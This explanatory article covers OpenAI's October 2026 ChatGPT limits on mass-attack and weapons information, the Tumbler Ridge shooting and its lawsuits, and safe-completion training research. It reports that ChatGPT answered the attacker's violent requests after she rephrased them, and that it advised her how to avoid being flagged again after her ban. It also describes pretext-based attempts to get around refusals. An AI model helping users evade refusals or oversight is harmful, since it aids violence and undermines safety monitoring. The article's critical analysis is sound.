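# ChatGPT's October 2026 limits on violence and weapons information: what applies to teenagers and what applies to everyone

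## What did OpenAI announce, and which limits apply at any age?

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, would give all users less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also limit practical information about weapons and security systems, but only for users whom OpenAI treats as under 18. A news site used the phrase "regardless of a user's age" in a headline about teen safety. The phrase refers to the limits on past attacks, not to those on weapons information.

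OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, apparently across all its products combined, in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference.

Teenagers get a separate version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls the under-18 experience and has marketed since August as ChatGPT for Teens. It is for ages 13 to 17, and its worldwide rollout began on 18 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT switches users to this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

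ChatGPT for Teens launched with tighter rules on suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual conversation, and with study help that aims to teach rather than give finished answers (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). It also restricted violence from the start, according to Bloomberg's launch-day report, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT For Teens, Focuses on Safety and Deeper Learning* (2026). The October announcement therefore tightened a version of ChatGPT that already filtered violent content.

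### The sentence and the headline

OpenAI announced the limits in a blog post titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens", and several news sites reported it over the following days. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web on 31 October, quoted OpenAI's statement: "These limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking."

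The placement of the sentence makes clear that "these limits" refers to the limits on information about past attacks. Constantin put the sentence under a sub-heading about less detail on past attacks "for everyone", straight after describing what ChatGPT will withhold about them. The weapons rules for teenagers appear elsewhere in her article, without the phrase. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), an unsigned blog article that goes through OpenAI's post measure by measure, also applies the words about age to past mass attacks and covers the rules for teenagers under a separate heading.

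The confusion arose because The Next Web gave Constantin's article two titles. Readers who opened the page saw the one quoted above, which is accurate. The site supplied a different title for search results and social-media previews, "ChatGPT teen safety: limits apply 'regardless of a user's age'". The quotation is genuine, but "ChatGPT teen safety" wrongly ties it to the rules for teenagers. Someone who saw only the preview could reasonably have concluded that adults would now get the teenagers' version of ChatGPT.

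Other newsrooms avoided the mistake by putting at most one of the two limits in the headline. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) both led with teenagers and weapons. (Chen's "firearms" is narrower than OpenAI's wording, which covers weapons generally and security systems too.) Europa Press' *ChatGPT limitará la información que ofrece sobre ataques masivos* (2026) led with mass attacks and left out teenagers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, led with a figure from the same post, the number of times OpenAI had reported users to the authorities between July and September. All of these headlines are correct, but readers couldn't learn from any of them that there were two limits with different audiences.

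The two limits are also easy to confuse because neither makes an exception for innocent purposes. OpenAI will cut detail about past attacks for users of any age, whatever their reason for asking, and will cut weapons information for teenagers even when the question looks harmless.

### Who comes under which limit

The *all-user limits* cut detail about past mass attacks for users of any age, whatever their reason for asking. The *teen limits* cut practical information about weapons and security systems for users whom OpenAI treats as under 18.

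If a 40-year-old historian and a 15-year-old pupil each ask ChatGPT to reconstruct a particular shooting, including the attacker's equipment and where he got it, the all-user limits apply and both should get a reduced answer. If they each ask how a certain kind of burglar alarm detects movement, the teen limits may shorten the pupil's answer, even if nothing in the chat hints at violence, while the historian's answer should not change. How often a pupil would notice the difference depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets "practical information", and a question about alarms may be too ordinary to trigger the teen limits.

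Adults can also face limits on weapons information. In the passage that Bot Mutiny relays, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence and the information could be misused. This rule has no age condition. OpenAI added that it is "working to apply those stricter limits when we predict someone is under 18", with or without signs of violent intent. The word "those" suggests that the teen limits are at least partly the same limits, applied without requiring warning signs in recent chats.

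The other complication is that the teen limits apply to users whom OpenAI "treats as under 18", and its age estimates can be wrong in both directions. An adult misclassified as a teenager will come under the teen limits until they confirm they are an adult through Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI. A sixteen-year-old who claims to be thirty and is classified as an adult will not come under them. These errors don't affect the all-user limits, which apply regardless of age.

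Two other measures apply to adults as well as teenagers, depending on how they use ChatGPT. Reuters reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when any user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The limits on past attacks are the only new measures in the announcement that apply to every user regardless of age or behaviour.

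The new limits add to older rules. ChatGPT already had to refuse help with planning or carrying out violence, and it already faced limits on helping teenagers find or obtain weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). In October, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles questions that fall short of a request for help with an attack.

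### The measures and their status

The table lists the measures as Bot Mutiny, Constantin and EconoTimes reported them from OpenAI's post. The last column shows each measure's status on the day of the announcement. "Within weeks" refers to OpenAI's general statement that its safeguards "will begin rolling out in the next few weeks".

| Measure | Who is covered | What triggers it | Status on 30 October 2026 |
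|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail on past mass attacks (all-user limits) | Every user | A question about a past attack or attacker, whatever the reason for asking | Within weeks |
| More cautious answers after warning signs | Every user | Signs of possible violence in recent chats, plus a request for information open to misuse | Within weeks |
| Less practical information on weapons and security systems (teen limits) | Users whom OpenAI treats as under 18 | The subject of the question, even with no sign of violent intent | Within weeks; OpenAI was "working to apply" part of this |
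| Automatic ending of a chat | Every user | Signs that the user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone | Within weeks |
| Temporary pause of an account | Every user | Several chats ended for that reason | Within weeks, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Alert to parents about a deactivated account | Parents with an account linked to a teenager's | OpenAI shuts the teenager's account over violence | In force since July 2026 |
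| Alert to parents about a paused account | Parents with an account linked to a teenager's | OpenAI pauses the teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence | OpenAI was "working to introduce" it |
| Stronger age prediction | Users of any age, with stricter rules for those it places under 18 | New signals as a person goes on using ChatGPT | In force |
| Community Safety Report | The public | The calendar: one report every six months | First report due in early 2027 |

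Some items on this list predate October. OpenAI launched age prediction in 2025, and the post announced that the company had since strengthened it. The alert about deactivated accounts dates from July. Moonshot, a firm that monitors and counters violence online, worked with OpenAI on the alert, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. OpenAI was already banning accounts that it judged to have broken its rules on violent activity.

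The alert for paused accounts was at an earlier stage of development. If OpenAI starts pausing accounts before that alert is ready, it will tell parents when it permanently closes a teenager's account but not when it pauses one. A pause is milder and would often come before a closure, when a parent might still be able to help.

The status of the teen limits is less clear, because OpenAI described them in two ways. In its passage on teenagers, it presented the further weapons limits as a step it was taking, but in its passage on warning signs, it said only that it was "working to apply" stricter limits to people it predicts are under 18. Both statements can be true if some restrictions come before others, but OpenAI gave no separate date for any of them. It also said only that the rollout of the whole package would begin within weeks, so the release could be gradual, with some accounts changing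 well before others. In November, users of two accounts could therefore have received different answers to the same question without either answer being an error.

OpenAI's public change logs give little indication of which limits are live. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the 30 October entry covers switching between accounts on a phone, and the entries back to late September do not mention the new limits. Five notes dated 10 to 13 November in OpenAI's *റിലീസ് കുറിപ്പുകൾ* (2026), the Malayalam edition of a similar page, cover topics such as a payment wallet and the retirement of older voice modes. This is weak evidence of delay, because both pages mostly announce products, models and subscription changes, and OpenAI could change what ChatGPT declines to answer without listing it on either page.

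The news reports also don't show whether ChatGPT follows the rules. Constantin and Rijo report what OpenAI wrote, and Bot Mutiny acknowledges that it relied only on the company's page and did not test ChatGPT. These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI promised, including which promise covers which users.

OpenAI plans to publish its own evidence in the Community Safety Report, which the opening of the post calls a "Community Safeguards Report". The first report will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI announced the new limits on 30 October and planned to start them some weeks later, so that report can include at most two months of experience with them.

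## What led OpenAI to tighten its rules on violence?

OpenAI came under sustained scrutiny over violence in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The attacker had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without telling the police. By the end of October, the company faced 37 lawsuits from survivors and victims' families, another from the province and others from nine US states. OpenAI does not appear to have named any of these events as a reason for the October limits, so the connection is an inference from the timing and content of the new rules.

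### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user was describing scenarios of gun violence. Some safety staff wanted to alert the police. After a debate among staff, company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for reporting, according to an April article in Mother Jones (2026) that drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. A Canadian report on the site Seek Your Sounds quoted that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI added that it tries not to report people too readily, because a visit from the police can be distressing.

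The company banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It later confirmed it had considered contacting them, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT.

On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and a member of staff at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

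OpenAI happened to have a meeting with provincial officials the next day. The province says the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker at the meeting, and asked for a contact at the RCMP the day after. OpenAI says it approached the RCMP "proactively" after hearing of the shooting. These statements are compatible, and neither shows whether the OpenAI staff at the meeting knew about the attacker's account.

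The second account became public on 26 February. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said the company had discovered it only after the RCMP announced the attacker's name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The attacker had somehow got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. O'Leary set out "immediate steps" in response to the killings, including stronger protocols for contacting the police (CP24, 2026).

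OpenAI also said that changes it had already made would have sent the attacker's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). That comes close to conceding that the old threshold was too high. But nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a report in June 2025, or whether it would have prevented the attack. There were also warning signs outside ChatGPT, including an online game the attacker had made that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall, according to CP24. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will look at the role of AI, possible failures by the state, the source of the weapons and access to mental health care in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass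 shooting* (2026).

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town to apologise that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

On 28 April OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a general description of its safeguards. The post opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against officials, but names no particular attack. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the omission, noting that OpenAI ended the post by promising to improve without explaining why it needed to.

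In its April post, OpenAI said it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out detailed operational instructions. Under the October rules, a good reason would no longer get a user a fuller answer about a past mass attack.

### The attacker's conversations with ChatGPT

For seven months the public knew very little about what the attacker had discussed with ChatGPT. On 24 September Mother Jones, a US magazine, published an investigation by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. In an interview with the Canadian network CTV News, Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the attacker's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

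According to Follman, the attacker's two accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm that she had uploaded. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got round the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly. In at least one exchange, it refused a violent request and then answered it once she presented it differently. Follman also reported that after she told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account, it advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

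Follman reported that her final exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the shooting, were about the timing of school shootings, including well-known ones. This is the part of his investigation closest to the all-user limits, but it matches them only loosely. Those limits target reconstructions of past attacks and, according to Bot Mutiny, detailed comparisons of the harm done. Whether they would also have covered her questions about timing depends on how broadly OpenAI applies them.

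Follman said OpenAI had declined to answer any of the questions he sent in several rounds over some months, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If they hadn't, OpenAI's detection failed for months on a user it had already banned, whereas a flag would mean the failure came afterward. OpenAI says it did not know of the second account until after the shooting. That suggests nobody at the company had connected it to the banned user, but a program may still have flagged the conversations.

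OpenAI had made some similar points earlier, saying that it was better at detecting people who repeatedly break its rules and that it would report the first account to the police if it found that account today.

The investigation has limits as evidence. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the magazine does not disclose its sources, so outsiders can't check the transcripts. Follman also selected his examples from a much longer record, so they can show that ChatGPT gave certain answers but not how often it refused.

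Even so, Canada's federal government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was shocked, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

In November, a new media report alleged that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). The article is dated 24 November, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced its new limits, so that publicity played no part in them.

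### Other attacks linked to ChatGPT

In an earlier attack, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas in January 2025. Investigation logs showed that the perpetrator had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This evidence is comparatively good because it comes from records of what he asked.

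A 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured seven others, had larger legal consequences. The main suspect, a 20-year-old student, had used ChatGPT extensively beforehand, according to Futurism's *Facilitated by ChatGPT*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI's activities had "facilitated" the shooting and is conducting a criminal investigation of the company. Bond writes more cautiously that the accused gunman "allegedly consulted ChatGPT for advice".

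A school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 often appears in the same lists. ASIS International, citing an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, writes that a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with "a chatbot" before stabbing three classmates. ASIS does not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT, so the case is better evidence about chatbots in general than about OpenAI. The law firm Edelson had also sued OpenAI over a killing in Connecticut before it took on the Tumbler Ridge cases, as it mentions in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The public claim about the Connecticut killing comes from one party to a lawsuit.

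It is hard to know how much weight to put on such a list. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so some people who commit violence will have used ChatGPT, just as they will have used search engines. A chat record is more informative when it shows what ChatGPT answered and whether the answer gave the person something they would have struggled to get elsewhere. The published accounts of the Las Vegas and Florida cases give more detail about the questions than the answers. The Mother Jones investigation describes the answers at length, which may be one reason it caused so much more alarm. Even in that case, nobody can say whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

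### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In April the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman. On 2 September people who had been at the school that day, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. British Columbia is also suing, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the killings, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

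The survivors' and families' two main claims are that OpenAI should have warned the police in June 2025 and that it aided and abetted the shooting through ChatGPT. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the September plaintiffs support the second claim by alleging that OpenAI gave the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement". Limits on what ChatGPT will tell people relate to this claim, while the changes OpenAI promised in February, on contacting the police, relate to the first.

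The September complaints also contain a new allegation that in 2025 OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the company's investigators, who had recommended telling the RCMP. That team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim is true but does not know it at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

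Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that political and public relations considerations play no part in such cases. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not deny that the investigators recommended a report to the police.

The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened. OpenAI accepts that it flagged the account, considered going to the police and decided against it. They disagree about who made that decision, why, and whether it was defensible. Whether it was defensible may depend largely on the difference between a *credible* threat and an *imminent* one. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be imminent as well. Both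 sides could be right about the facts if the investigators took the threat seriously but saw no sign that an attack was close. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI should have required the danger to be imminent.

Some critics think the company should not be making that choice. Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He told NPR that Tumbler Ridge showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves rather than legally requiring them to report violent threats.

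### The suits by US states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, becoming the first US state to sue the company. The state accuses OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. The civil suit is separate from Uthmeier's criminal investigation of the university shooting.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they too allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

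Violence is only one part of the eight states' case against OpenAI. Their central allegation is about what the company told the public, so they can cite many kinds of harm, whereas the Tumbler Ridge families have to connect OpenAI's conduct to one particular attack. A new safeguard for teenagers could therefore help OpenAI with the states but do little for its defence over Tumbler Ridge.

All these cases were at an early stage when OpenAI announced its new limits. The 30 September complaints were eight weeks old and the eight-state suit was 16 days old. News reports on the cases describe allegations and denials, not court findings.

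Published totals for the private suits differ widely, mainly because journalists have counted different things:

- Bond, using NPR's review of legal filings, counted more than 30 suits *before* the September complaints. That figure covers OpenAI and other AI companies, with ChatGPT involved in most of the cases.
- Harrison Dupré, writing for the technology site Futurism two days after the September filings, counted more than 50 against OpenAI alone, with the 30 new ones included.
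- Tech Policy Press wrote in October of "more than a dozen" private suits against OpenAI over alleged harms.

The first two figures are easy to reconcile. The third looks far too low, unless Tech Policy Press left out the Tumbler Ridge cases. Subtracting those 37 from Futurism's total of just over 50 leaves a little more than a dozen, which fits the third figure, although that may be a coincidence.

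### Did these events cause the October limits?

OpenAI gave a general aim in October: to prevent violence in the real world, according to C-Level's *OpenAI anuncia mais restrições no acesso de adolescentes a informações sobre armas* (2026), a Reuters report on a Brazilian business site. The site linked those words to an article about Florida's investigation of the university shooting, but an editor seems to have added the link, and it is not evidence of what OpenAI had in mind.

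In February, OpenAI presented its changes on contacting the police as a response to Tumbler Ridge. It was less direct later, but we can't infer much from that, because a company with 37 lawsuits pending over one attack has an obvious reason not to describe a new rule as the remedy for it.

OpenAI announced the limits five weeks after the Mother Jones investigation and about two weeks after the eight states sued, which suggests a connection. The investigation was news mainly to the public, because OpenAI holds the conversations and had known since February that both accounts belonged to the attacker. If the chats persuaded the company to change its rules, it took more than eight months to announce the change. Publicity and lawsuits explain the late October announcement better than a new discovery does, though OpenAI may have needed that long to develop the measures.

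Part of the October package continued earlier work, which gives some support to that last possibility. In April OpenAI said that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or several separate ones, and promised to say more. It later published a post describing work of this kind on self-harm and harm to others. The October rule on more cautious answers after warning signs looks like the next step, and OpenAI might well have taken it without the events of September.

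The all-user limits are harder to explain that way, since they depart from what OpenAI said in April about historical and educational questions. But they do fit the Tumbler Ridge chats. The attacker asked about earlier shootings on the day of her own, and she had learned that ChatGPT might answer a refused request if she presented it differently. A rule that ignores the user's stated reason removes one way to get around a refusal. Research on whether attackers imitate earlier attackers could also have led OpenAI to the same rule without Tumbler Ridge.

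The teen limits correspond less closely to the attacks. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18 at the time of the shooting and the Florida suspect was 20, so the teen limits would not have covered either of them then if OpenAI had estimated their ages correctly. The Tumbler Ridge attacker may still have been 17 when OpenAI flagged her first account. The teen limits correspond much more closely to the complaint by Florida and the eight other states that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for children.

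## What will ChatGPT withhold from every user, and why does the reason for asking not count?

For every user, ChatGPT is to avoid reconstructing past mass attacks, which includes describing the weapons and equipment the attackers used and how they got them. It is also to avoid comparing in detail how much harm attacks caused. Bot Mutiny, which closely paraphrases OpenAI's post, reports that ChatGPT will withhold these details even when other websites offer them.

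People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, how to recognise warning signs and how to prevent violence. The limits roughly allow questions about an attack's consequences but not its mechanics. The limit on comparisons is an exception, because a death toll is a consequence. OpenAI restricts comparisons because they could increase an attacker's notoriety, according to the Spanish version of its statement quoted by Europa Press. OpenAI may mean that detailed comparisons generally add to notoriety, or that it will restrict only the ones that do. On the second reading, ChatGPT might still provide a table of casualties for a public health paper but would refuse to rank named killers.

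Published accounts of the post also don't define "mass attack". The term could cover only recent shootings and bombings, or it could also cover wartime massacres and events from a century ago, which would include a lot of ordinary history teaching. OpenAI probably means modern attacks by individuals and small groups, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT will refuse such questions or answer them more briefly. "Less detail" suggests a shorter answer, but the Polish technology journalist Joanna Marteklas (2026), in *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* ("Is OpenAI taking care of safety or just washing its hands?"), expects ChatGPT to cut off questions about weapons and the scale of harm immediately. OpenAI plans to update the restrictions, so each reading could be right at a different time.

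### Four harmless questions

Suppose a pupil writing an essay asks how a school shooting changed the town where it happened, and which warning signs people missed. OpenAI explicitly allows both subjects. If the pupil then asks what happened on the day, ChatGPT will have to summarise the attack without reconstructing it, and OpenAI hasn't said where a summary becomes a reconstruction. The date, the place and the number of deaths should be allowed, because ChatGPT could hardly discuss the victims without them. A minute-by-minute account of the attacker's movements would almost certainly be withheld.

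A historian of gun laws might ask how the attackers in five particular shootings obtained their guns, because she wants to know whether a proposed law would have stopped any of them. Her purpose is to prevent violence, and OpenAI says people can still use ChatGPT for that. But ChatGPT should withhold the answer, because OpenAI specifically named this detail as restricted. She might do better to ask a general question, such as what share of attackers buy their guns legally, because answering it doesn't require reconstructing any single attack.

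A reporter covering a new attack might ask whether it is the country's deadliest in 20 years. ChatGPT can probably answer yes or no and give one earlier example, because that comparison of harm is not *detailed*. A ranked list with casualty figures and attackers' names looks like what OpenAI wants to stop.

The Florida State University case suggests why OpenAI might worry about such lists. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the student accused of the shooting had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details. A media scholar studying which attacks get covered might also ask almost the same question about victims.

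Finally, suppose a novelist wants help with a scene in which students hide from a gunman at a college she has invented. The all-user limits shouldn't apply because her story involves no past attack, though ChatGPT would still leave out anything that worked as instructions. The limits do apply if she asks it to copy a real attacker's equipment and movements. A real attack with the names changed is harder to judge, because ChatGPT would have to recognise the event, and it is unclear how closely a story must follow the facts to count as a reconstruction.

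The occupations in these examples make no difference to the result. If the historian and the novelist swapped questions, they would swap answers too.

### What changed since April

OpenAI's rules were looser in April. In a post on community safety that month, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to distinguish dangerous conversations from fictional, historical, political and personal discussions of violence. ChatGPT could answer neutral questions if it left out operational instructions, but would refuse requests for help that could "meaningfully enable violence".

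The April policy depended on whether someone could use the answer to carry out violence. Part of the October limits follows from the same idea. An account of how an attacker obtained a weapon can serve as instructions, even if a historian asked for it and ChatGPT wrote it in the past tense. OpenAI acknowledged in April that the line between benign and harmful uses could be subtle, and it now draws that line more strictly by limiting reconstructions.

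The limit on comparisons needs another justification, because a table of death tolls doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. Any harm would come from making attackers famous or giving someone a record to beat, and whether that happens is a question for research on imitation. In October OpenAI therefore began restricting some information because of what it might *motivate*, a concern it did not mention when it wrote about historical questions in April.

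The October limits are also in tension with OpenAI's stated principle of treating adults like adults. Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old and an adult. In his example, as quoted by the security company Malwarebytes, ChatGPT should not provide suicide instructions by default, but he treated an adult's request for help with a fictional story depicting a suicide as a different matter. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would permit adults to have creative-writing conversations of this kind. The user's age and purpose both mattered in that case, but neither will matter for requests about past mass attacks.

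The contrast is smaller than it first appears, though. In Altman's example, the adult's purpose justified depicting a suicide, but Altman didn't suggest that it should also justify providing a method. ChatGPT will presumably still depict an invented attack for an adult novelist. People who need the real facts, such as the historian, lose the most because fiction is no substitute.

### Judging the question or judging the answer

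OpenAI had already been moving away from relying on users' apparent reasons. Its earlier method, refusal training, taught a model to answer acceptable requests in full and decline unacceptable ones. The model had to infer what the user intended, which is difficult with *dual-use* requests, where the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives.

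*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's accompanying research paper, showed how easily wording could change the response of a model trained to refuse. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The details would have been equally useful to a bomber in either case, but o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began more bluntly, by asking how to light the material.

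Their alternative was to train the model to judge its own answer. A *safe completion* is an answer that helps as much as it can without crossing a line set by a written safety policy. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving only high-level information, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. In the second, it produces answers and receives a reward for each one. The scoring system rates the answer's helpfulness, *h*, and its safety, *s*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is the two multiplied together:

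*r = h × s*

In an invented example, a full reconstruction of an attack might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that covered the aftermath but left out the weapons might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. Training would push the model towards the partial answer. A bare refusal would get a very low reward, however safe it was, because it helps nobody.

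OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. For example, ChatGPT can give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not a working guide.

The user's intent still matters under the policy. If someone states a clear wish to do harm, the model should refuse even information it would normally give. But a good reason doesn't get a user past the limit on what an answer may contain. Similarly, under the October rules, signs of possible violence will make ChatGPT more cautious, but an innocent purpose won't make it share more about past attacks.

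Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe as the other on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. They also compared GPT-5's reasoning version, trained on safe completions, with o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but these gains can't all be attributed to the new training because the two models differed in many other ways.

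On malicious prompts, the experimental model's helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but some of this improvement is less impressive than it sounds. A model could gain a whole point by adding safety education to its refusals, because the scale scored a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety education 2. On benign and dual-use prompts, where a user might have had a legitimate need, the gains were significant but small.

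Human reviewers also preferred the new answers. The researchers showed them pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts, without telling them which model wrote each response or giving them OpenAI's policy. Reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. This is better evidence than the automatic safety scores, because the reviewers weren't judging OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own rules.

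*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that extends this idea by replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. One method in that research steers a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. *ALTSTEER* itself tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. That may suit rules like the all-user limits, where the developer has already decided what to withhold and the remaining problem is how the model can still be useful.

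Reports of the October announcement don't explain how OpenAI will train ChatGPT to follow the new limits. OpenAI could use safe completions and rewrite the policy that defines a safe answer. It is still judging the answer rather than the person, but for this one subject the standard is stricter than the 2025 test of meaningful facilitation. ChatGPT is to withhold any fact that belongs to a reconstruction, even one that anyone can find in an encyclopaedia and that may therefore do little to make an attack easier.

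### The argument for ignoring the reason

ChatGPT has no reliable way to check why someone is asking. A person planning an attack can type "I'm a historian" as easily as a professor can. If OpenAI made an exception for historians, people would soon learn which words worked, and the exception would in effect be open to everyone. It would mainly penalise honest users who hadn't thought to give a reason.

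Yuan and colleagues describe attempts to get around safety rules by starting with a respectable pretext, such as coursework or security research, and then moving from general discussion to materials, tools and quantities. ChatGPT reportedly refused a violent request from the Tumbler Ridge attacker, then answered it after she presented it differently.

Once people know that stating a certain purpose will get them an answer, the statement gives ChatGPT little evidence about who is dangerous. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask for a reconstruction is dangerous. If dangerous people claim to be historians as often as everyone else does, then one in 100,000 self-declared historians is dangerous too.

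The impossibility of checking people's reasons is a good argument for treating everyone alike, but it doesn't settle how much everyone should get. OpenAI could also treat people alike by giving them all the full account, as a public library does. With the invented figure above, withholding that account would turn away 99,999 harmless people to hinder one dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if the answer would help the attacker a great deal and the others would lose little without it. The case for the all-user limits depends on those two quantities.

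OpenAI could also try to verify a user's purpose instead of taking their word for it. It already checks some adults' ages through Persona, and it could in principle check a university post or a press card. But users would have to share more personal information, and OpenAI would have to decide who counts as a journalist. Freelancers, students and amateur historians would probably be excluded. A single rule for everyone is cruder but avoids these problems.

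### Public facts, lost uses and needless refusals

OpenAI restricts detailed information about attacks even though it accepts that the information is already public. Newspapers, court records and official inquiries describe many attacks in great detail, and a determined person can read them.

Marteklas replies that information about weapons and violence was online before, but chatbots have made it incomparably easier to get. Users no longer have to search for anything, she writes, and a chatbot can lead them through a crime one request at a time. She thinks the changes are necessary and overdue, even though she suspects that OpenAI's real motive is to protect itself legally. Her article is an opinion piece and reports no test of how much help ChatGPT gives.

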